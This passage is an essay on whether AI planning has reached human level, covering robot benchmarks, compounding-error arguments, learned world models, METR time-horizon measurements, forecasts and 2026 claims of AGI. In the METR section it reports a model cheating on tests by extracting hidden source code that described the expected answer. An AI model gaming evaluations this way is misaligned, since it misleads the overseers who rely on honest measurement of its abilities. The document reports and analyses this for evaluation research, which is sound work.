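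To find out which skills fail, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment just before each skill began, so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect the attempt. They told the systems what to do and gave them twice as long as the person in the demonstration had taken. Some types of skill still failed often and others rarely, and skills that depend on contact with objects were persistent bottlenecks. Planning can't have caused these failures, because the systems didn't have to choose the next step. The experiment doesn't show how often they would have chosen the wrong skill by themselves.

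### Does carrying out a plan belong to planning?

Suppose a person who is paralysed from the neck down directs a carer through cooking a dinner. They decide what to start first, notice that the sauce is about to burn and have the carer turn down the heat. Almost everyone would agree that this person plans well, but they would count as a poor planner if planning included moving one's own hands. On the view that planning does not include physical execution, the dishwasher results have little bearing on human-level planning, and a benchmark such as Plan-Bench (2026) is right to leave execution out.

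The opposing view is that a plan is only good if somebody can carry it out. The person in the example knows roughly what a carer's hands can do, perhaps from years of cooking before they were paralysed, and would not ask for a full pot to be lifted by its rim. A language model has no such experience, and its knowledge of grips and weights comes mostly from text and pictures. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the model was told to use the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The robot could already do this, so the model lacked knowledge that a human planner would have used.

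Such knowledge matters because a planner needs it to estimate the probabilities in the formula for uncertain effects, given in the section on what counts as planning. Suppose a robot can reach directly for the distant soft toy, with a 20 percent chance of success, or pull the towel under it, with a 70 percent chance. A model that wrongly puts the chance of reaching it directly at 90 percent will choose the worse plan, even if its reasoning is otherwise flawless. Planning therefore includes predicting what one's hands can do, noticing when an action has failed, and changing the plan. It doesn't include the strength or precision of the hands.

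By this standard, a robot fails at planning if it skips the radio's button, but not if it presses the button too gently. Repeating the same failed movement is also a planning failure, even if the first miss was only clumsy. A dish slipping out of a sensible grip isn't evidence against the claim about planning, but it does count against a claim that the model can do housework.

A fair comparison between a model and a person would have the same robot or helper carry out both their plans. A person could watch through the robot's cameras and name subtasks for the same controller, or the model could give instructions to a human helper who follows them literally. The demonstrations in BEHAVIOR-1K come from people steering the simulated robot by remote control. They show that the robot's body can do these tasks, although the people controlled its movements as well as choosing the steps.

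## Long tasks, reliability and forecasts

The unwashed dishes and laundry show what models could not do in late 2026, but not what later models will do. People who call human-level planning "reachable" can mean three different things:

- A machine could do it in principle.
- The present kind of model could do it, meaning a large network that learns to predict text and images and then improves through reinforcement learning.
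- Some model will probably do it by a stated date.

Of the three claims, the easiest to accept is that machines could in principle plan as well as people. People plan with their brains, which are physical systems, so some machine could plan equally well unless brains do something that no machine can reproduce. Bylander's proof that planning is intractable in general doesn't rule this out, because it applies to people too. But such a machine might work nothing like today's models. On the other two claims, critics mostly argue from how the models work, and forecasters mostly argue from how fast the models have improved.

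### Errors that add up

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of system. In lectures from 2023 on, he argued that a program that produces its answer one token at a time can't be reliable over long answers. If every step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of getting n steps right is

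(1 − e)ⁿ

With 99 percent accuracy per step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a plan of 1,000 steps almost never succeeds.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that nobody ever repairs a mistake. If the system notices and fixes a share c of its errors before they do any damage, the chance becomes

(1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

Catching nine errors in ten reduces the rate of uncaught errors from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step. A 100-step plan then succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step plan 37 percent. A tenfold cut in uncaught errors therefore allows plans ten times as long at the same reliability, so a seemingly small improvement in accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model completes.

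How much correcting errors helps depends on the task. A programmer can run tests after every change and restore an earlier version, but a cook can't take salt back out of a soup. A model also has to notice the error first. On written planning problems, errors have become rare enough for very long plans. GPT-4 failed most small block puzzles, while GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. Compounding errors make long tasks harder, but they don't set a fixed limit on what this kind of model can do.

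### Planning with a learned world model

LeCun's other argument concerns what planning requires. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed that a planner needs a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to, and that a machine should learn it largely by observing the world. His design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a compact description of the next scene instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A robot can plan with it as follows:

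1. An encoder turns the camera image at time t into a set of vectors, zₜ.
2. A predictor takes zₜ and a possible action aₜ, and estimates the next state, zₜ₊₁.
3. The encoder also turns a picture of the goal into vectors, z_goal.
4. The planner tries out many sequences of H actions in the predictor. It keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, meaning those with the smallest ‖z_H − z_goal‖², and generates variations of them.
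5. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, looks again and repeats the process.

The system compares alternatives by their predicted consequences, which the rhyme experiments never showed a language model doing.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) applied the idea at scale, learning from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of an arm's movements. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm picked up objects and put them in a new place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. However, people did the part of the planning that divides a task into subgoals, by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the object already in the gripper.

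In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that part. They point out that a goal picture is hard to obtain for a complex task and gives little guidance when the goal is further away than the model can reliably predict. Errors compound in world models too, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state.

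The LAGO system takes an instruction in words. Its predictor estimates both the effect of an action and what the scene should look like once a given fraction of the task is done. With four subgoals, it predicts the scene at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent completion. It predicts each subgoal directly from the current image, so an error in one doesn't carry over to the next. The planner searches for actions that bring the robot close to the subgoals, giving more weight to the early ones. LAGO predicts all the subgoals again at every planning step. On long routes that curved around hazards, it succeeded more than twice as often as a system that had learned to imitate the same demonstrations. It also beat planners that worked from pictures of the goal, although it simulated only ten steps ahead at a time.

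These results support LeCun's view that a learned world model is useful for planning. They don't show that multimodal models need a world model of this design to plan, or that these models lack one of their own. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in six months, and the program that GPT-6 Astra wrote there to predict the patrols' movements was a world model in code.

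LeCun could reply that simple rules can describe a maze of coloured cells but not a wet plate, and the dishwasher results fit this reply. But OpenAI's newest model succeeded twice as often on real robot arms as its predecessor from two months earlier, so this difficulty doesn't look like a fixed limit of the current kind of model.

### METR's time horizon

The usual argument from trends relies on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A task's difficulty is measured by how long people need to complete it. For example, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, human programmers need about eight hours to write custom code for graphics chips in a trade-execution tool without losing any of the tool's functions.

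METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. METR then runs a model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

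P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent.

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points give a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would reach 99 percent success at tasks of half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks.

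A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model spends on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. It wants to measure work in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as tracking down a fault in a complex system.

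The results for GPT-5 also test LeCun's formula. If small errors added up at a constant rate, GPT-5 would have about a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, and would succeed on all six runs for only one task in 64. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures must have come from something particular to the task that it couldn't do, rather than from accumulated random errors.

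Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors introduced the measure and estimated a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports faster growth among more recent models, with a doubling time of 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

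The time horizons are less certain than their trend. After METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, to more than three and a half hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But if those times were off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

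Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

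A more basic problem for a claim about human level is that the measure uses a fixed success rate, although people fail at long tasks too. A model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks is worse than professionals if they complete 90 percent, and better if they complete 30 percent. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore estimates the task length at which the model's success rate falls below people's. The horizon in the title, for Claude Opus 4.5, is more than 800,000 years, but it would drop to 35.9 minutes if people with better incentives had done about twice as well on the longest tasks. When the two success-rate curves run close together, a small shift in either can move their crossing point enormously, so the comparison is reliable only if the human baseline is accurate.

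### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results on a partly new set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that call for judgment. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

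Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI systems for METR's own research, a planning problem with no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR did rate the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can evidently pass METR's bar without being one its researchers would use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

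Measurement has become harder, partly because few long tasks have known human times. Before the update, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. Getting three successful times for a 40-hour task takes at least 120 hours of skilled work, and more if anyone fails.

Models had also nearly reached the limit of what the old task set could measure. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the set's 228 tasks were as long as 16 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. If a model solves nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent lies beyond the data. Judgment tasks avoid this ceiling, but people have to grade them,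 and METR has too few to establish a trend.

Cheating is a further problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts such runs:

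| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it avoided. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, because it might have been able to do the task without the shortcut. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

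### From software to sight

A long software horizon is good evidence that a model can keep a goal in view, divide up the work and recover from errors over many steps. These skills make up much of planning in any domain. But software suits these models unusually well because the whole situation is available as text, error messages show what went wrong, and most mistakes can be undone. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and clear success criteria.

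METR warns against applying the figures to other fields. It found similar exponential trends there, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In an extreme example from robotics, GPT-6.2 Astra usually failed to put a dish in a rack, which takes a person a few seconds, although its predecessor had a horizon of about a week in software. Researchers can't convert one horizon into the other, so to learn how far ahead a model can plan from sight, they would have to time people on visual tasks and fit a separate curve.

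### A forecast for 2026

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. That was her median, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra chose a higher median because progress seemed to have sped up recently.

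Cotra withdrew the forecast in early March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

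If a working week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the 80th percentile of the January forecast in September, with almost four months to go. If the longest horizon doubled every 3.6 months from then on, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. The January median was clearly too low and the March guess may be somewhat high, though the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 85 hours from 100. The forecasts also referred to METR's old tasks.

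Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for much longer. A month's work on a website divides naturally into parts such as a checkout page and an inventory list, whereas a one-hour code repair can't usefully be split line by line among different people. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to take part in projects of any size, with some copies of it managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Planning would then be the hardest part of a long project, and a high score on the separate pieces would not show that a model can do it.

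### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, a rising time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how well AI does on tasks such as choosing a research direction. The three researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which people and organisations change will matter more for AI's effects.

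A plausible explanation for the gap is that some tasks are much easier to check during reinforcement learning. A program can check answers in code, mathematics or classical planning thousands of times an hour, but nobody can do the same for a research plan whose value becomes clear after two years. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's tests on its own work showed a similar weakness, with no model meeting the employee standard.

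Companies have begun to publish data on how well AI models do their employees' work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the time horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

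These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Naam's comparison uses estimates derived from an index of other benchmarks, not METR's measurements of the same models. He also discusses the objection that some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible. Failures unrelated to task length can sharply shorten an 80 percent horizon. Suppose that 15 percent of assignments, short or long, fail because of a misunderstanding. The model then has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which on GPT-5's curve would cut the horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5. But misunderstandings also matter to an employer, and avoiding them is a part of planning that METR's complete instructions remove from the test.

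It isn't clear whether the gap between judgment and checkable work will last. Performance at designing tests rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year, which suggests that judgment lags but is improving. But two ratings on a coarse scale can't show whether the gap is shrinking or growing.

### Forecasts for 2027

Some forecasters expect the open-ended part to follow within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted on 10 November that AI would probably be able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. As recently as August, the most bullish of them had given a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

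They changed their minds mainly because another METR investigation found that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' work may have to go about ten times as fast to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If faster progress then leads to still better AI researchers, they speed up progress further.

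The public can't check the most important step, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, including their reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Several of the forecasts also extend a recent trend linearly or exponentially, and one of these trends is in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. Choosing experiments is open-ended planning, similar to what METR's staff tested when they asked models to design evaluations and found none they could use. If Lifland and colleagues are right, models will plan research better than the best people by the end of 2027. Even a model that could do "all white-collar work", which covers what people do at a desk, might not be able to follow a cook through a kitchen.

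## Whether human-level planning is a step toward general intelligence

Even a model that could follow the cook, and planned as well as a person in every kitchen and office, would not necessarily be closer to general intelligence. The argument that it would be has three premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: General intelligence includes the ability to reach unfamiliar goals.
- Premise 2: Reaching most such goals takes many steps that depend on one another.
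- Premise 3: Choosing those steps so that they lead to the goal is planning.
- Conclusion: Progress in planning is progress toward general intelligence.

### The origins of the argument

The argument goes back to the first years of AI. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram rejected the view, then common in psychology, that behaviour is a chain of responses to stimuli. They treated a loop of testing and acting as the basic unit of behaviour. Someone hammering a nail checks whether it is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, and checks again. Such loops nest inside larger ones, as when hammering is one step in building a shelf. Miller and his colleagues called the whole structure a Plan and compared it to a computer program.

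They drew heavily on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written the General Problem Solver with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s. The program compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon gave the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery, so the parent now has to get one from a repair shop.

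Newell and Simon called their program the General Problem Solver because its method didn't depend on the subject. The program itself was not general in practice, since it solved only about a dozen kinds of problem, and each time a person first had to describe the possible situations, actions and differences in its notation.

### Do people plan that much?

Premise 1 fits what the people who popularised the term AGI meant by it. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, quotes an early definition that includes learning to solve problems the system "didn't know about" when its makers created it. The premise doesn't imply that intelligence is only the ability to reach goals. Following the plot of a film or understanding a joke also takes intelligence, but hardly any planning.

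Premise 2 is more disputed. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, watched people use a photocopier whose help system had a plan for every copying job. The machine could detect only a few of its users' actions, so it often failed to detect that they had misunderstood an instruction. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people don't carry out plans the way a computer runs a program. For example, a canoeist may study the rapids from above and decide to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current and relies on skill.

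Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He built robots from layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors, with no central model of the world and no plan. One of them, Herbert, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. Brooks also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement than to produce reasoning, and inferred that reasoning is the easier part.

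Both arguments have good replies. The canoeist has to decide to keep left before the current sweeps the canoe along, and skill cannot make up for choosing the wrong side. Suchman herself regarded plans as a useful resource. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that a system with an internal model can also respond to its situation as it acts, as models in a harness now do.

David Kirsh replied to Brooks in 1991 that reacting works only while the surroundings show what the agent needs to know. The robot Herbert could react to a can in front of it, but no agent can react to guests arriving tomorrow. Robot vacuum cleaners illustrate the point. The first Roomba, which Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002, cleaned without a map, while later models map the home and plan a route.

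Suchman and Brooks therefore showed that general intelligence needs much besides planning, but not that it can do without planning. Brooks's inference from evolution also fits the models of late 2026, which can write valid plans of hundreds of steps but usually can't get a dish into a rack. If planning is one of the easier parts of intelligence for a machine, reaching human level at it is weaker evidence that the machine has the other parts.

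Premise 3 has an exception. Someone with a bunch of keys can open an unfamiliar door by trying each key in turn, which takes many steps but almost no planning. Trial and error works when attempts take little effort and mistakes are easy to undo. A wedding or a surgical operation doesn't meet those conditions, so someone has to plan it.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that general intelligence requires planning. Whether better planning brings a system closer to general intelligence depends on what currently limits the system. Suppose a household task requires a robot to read the scene correctly, plan well and move accurately, and its probabilities of success at these steps are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. It completes the task 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 41 percent of the time. Perfect planning would raise this to 45 percent, while perfect scene reading would raise it to 81 percent.

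### Component, sign or stage

People who call human-level planning a milestone may mean that general intelligence requires it, that it is sufficient evidence of general intelligence, or that it always appears at a certain point on the way there.

There is a strong case that planning is a necessary component of general intelligence, and some of the evidence comes from brain injuries. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage who still did well on intelligence tests. When the researchers sent them to do a few simple errands in a shopping street, the patients worked inefficiently, broke the rules and left errands undone. They had similar trouble organising their daily lives. This suggests that planning matters a great deal in ordinary life, and that people can lose much of their ability to plan while keeping the abilities that intelligence tests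 measure.

Planning ability isn't a sufficient sign of general intelligence, because conventional planners solve about as many hard written planning problems as the best language models and can do nothing else. Even a perfect planner, which by Bylander's proof could solve every problem in the very large class PSPACE, would need someone to rewrite each one as a planning problem first. For everyday problems, that rewriting takes much of the intelligence needed to solve them.

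Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes a similar claim about language. He calls it an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, because predicting text requires considerable knowledge of the world. A conventional planner doesn't gain broader abilities by getting better at planning, but a language model might, since it uses the same network for everything else. However, the small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained couldn't transfer its skill even to new planning domains.

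Children develop in fairly regular stages, and most sit before they walk, though some never crawl. AI systems have acquired abilities in a very different order from people. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog. GPT-5 could write very long valid plans but had no appreciable ability to form new long-term memories. We therefore can't infer from a model's human-level planning which abilities it still lacks.

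A planning test is more informative about a person than about a model. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a good planning score allows a reasonable guess about a person's other abilities. The same correlations may not hold for models.

### Planning in rival accounts of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by performance and generality. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "virtuoso" outperforms 99 percent of skilled adults. Planning has no level of its own. A system that planned better than 99 percent of skilled adults but could do nothing else would be a narrow virtuoso, like the chess computer Deep Blue. Still better planning would raise its performance level to superhuman, but the system would remain narrow.

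A later and more specific framework from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides human cognition into ten faculties. Planning is one of six parts of the faculty called executive functions, which also includes working memory and the ability to suppress a habit. Another faculty, problem solving, relies heavily on planning. Under this framework, a system that lags behind people in any faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. Poor planning can therefore keep a system from meeting that standard, though good planning alone is not enough to meet it. The paper also acknowledges that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

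*A Definition of AGI* gives planning one point out of 100. Its example question asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The days add up to 16, so each of the two travel days must count toward both cities. London has to come in the middle because of the flights, and Bucharest has to come last because of the friend. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

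GPT-4 didn't earn the planning point. GPT-5 did, but it scored only 57 out of 100 overall and zero out of ten for storing long-term memories. By this account, a model reached human-level planning in 2025 while still 43 points short of AGI. The standard for planning is low, though, since a short program could solve the example, which is nothing like running a six-month project. Planning is still required despite its small weight, because only a score of 100 counts as AGI.

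François Chollet's account, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), differs most from the others. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its existing knowledge and the amount of experience it gets, so a skill is only a product of intelligence. Planning deliveries well is therefore weak evidence of intelligence if a model has practised on a million of them, and much stronger evidence if it has seen only three. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) note in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that the 2025 winners of the competition based on Chollet's puzzles needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to solve 24 percent of the puzzles.

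On Chollet's account, human-level planning is a step toward general intelligence only if the system can learn to plan in new domains about as quickly as people do. Of the accounts, this one places the greatest demands on a planning test, because the examiner has to know what the model was trained on. It also best fits the first premise, which is about unfamiliar goals.

### What a score adds

Bayes' rule shows how far a planning score should change a person's belief that a system is general. If p is the belief before the test, g the share of general systems that pass and n the share of narrow ones, the belief after a pass is

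p × g / (p × g + (1 − p) × n)

Suppose someone starts with a belief of 20 percent, and 95 percent of general systems would pass. If 60 percent of narrow systems would pass too, a pass raises the belief only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48) = 28 percent. If only 10 percent of narrow systems would pass, it rises to 70 percent. The table adds what a failure would do, along with a test so hard that most general systems would fail it:

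| Kind of test | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems often pass | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Narrow systems rarely pass | 95% | 10% | 70% | 1% |
| Almost nothing passes | 10% | 0.1% | 96% | 18% |

In the first two rows, a failure is strong evidence against generality if the test is fair, because a general system would hardly ever fail. If poor images or a harness that loses information caused 40 percent of general systems to fail the test in the second row, a failure would lower the belief that the system is general to 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

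The history of AI suggests that people tend to underestimate how many narrow systems will pass a given test. Kahn gives the example of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that relied on stock questions such as "Why do you think that is?", convinced some users that it understood them. Eugene Goostman, a more elaborate chatbot, won a Turing test competition in 2014. Both lacked most human abilities. Narrow systems can already pass planning tests too. Conventional planners can pass tests made up of written problems, and the specialised ACE-Brain-0.7 can pass EgoPlan-Bench, so passing either test is weak evidence of generality.

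Passing many tests helps only if the tests are different enough. Passing ten independent tests like the one in the first row would raise the belief from 20 to 96 percent. If the tests were so similar that any system that passed one passed them all, ten passes would raise it only to 28 percent.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less definite than the headlines about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He described AGI's arrival as his personal belief and, as Fried notes, left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and expected either the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold.

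OpenAI's charter gives a more definite standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the company's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Epoch AI's October tests support her view, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work Astra did in them.

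Jensen Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived adds almost no evidence. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang had said so twice before and that the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed to Huang's financial interest. Nvidia's chips trained Astra. Someone who has announced AGI twice before, and whose company benefits from the announcement, might well announce it whether or not it is true. In March Huang had at least accepted the podcaster Lex Fridman's test of whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. According to Kahn, he later put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. His September post didn't mention the test.

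The strongest evidence in Astra's favour was its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, because the games required it to work out unfamiliar rules and goals. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress toward generalisation but did not call Astra an AGI, and had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed goals and predictable effects, so they leave out much of what makes planning hard elsewhere. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That explanation doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because ARC Prize ran the test itself.

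In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society compared Astra with many of the tests proposed over the decades and noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. For the Turing test, the comparison cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

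The society also warns against adding up what different systems can do. In the same week, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check, so the discovery is not evidence about Astra's abilities. If a company could count the achievements of several models together, a chess program and a translation program would look fairly general.

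### Ten tasks

Marcus replied to Huang with a list of ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agree that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. If AI systems do so by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If they don't, Brundage will give $20,000. The systems may adapt to each task, but ten completely separate systems don't count.

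Only four of the tasks on Roytburg's list are things one might expect of ordinary adults, such as following a new film and knowing when to laugh. Two require an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most able people achieve, including Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Roytburg presents the list as a description of what a well-educated adult can do, but an ordinary adult would fail the test, and so might a system with the same abilities. The list is therefore close to the last row of the table, where a pass is nearly conclusive and a failure changes little.

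One of the ten tasks tests planning fairly directly. The system has to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant, but the games in that benchmark are small coloured grids that wait for the player to move, and the task covers a much wider range of games. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in robot hardware. The list therefore omits the kind of planning that EgoPlan-Bench is meant to measure.

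In a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra appeared that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. AI may succeed at some of the hardest tasks before some of the easier ones. The Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of making great discoveries, and Astra's part in it is relevant to the task of translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. However, the bet requires the translation task to be done successfully for 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics.

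Other critics expected Astra to fail at some simple tasks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A few such failures would refute the claim that Astra matches all human abilities, even if it could do many Nobel-level tasks. But they wouldn't refute Agüera y Arcas's claim that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because by AGI he means a system that can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, not one that does all of them well.

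### Have the critics moved the bar?

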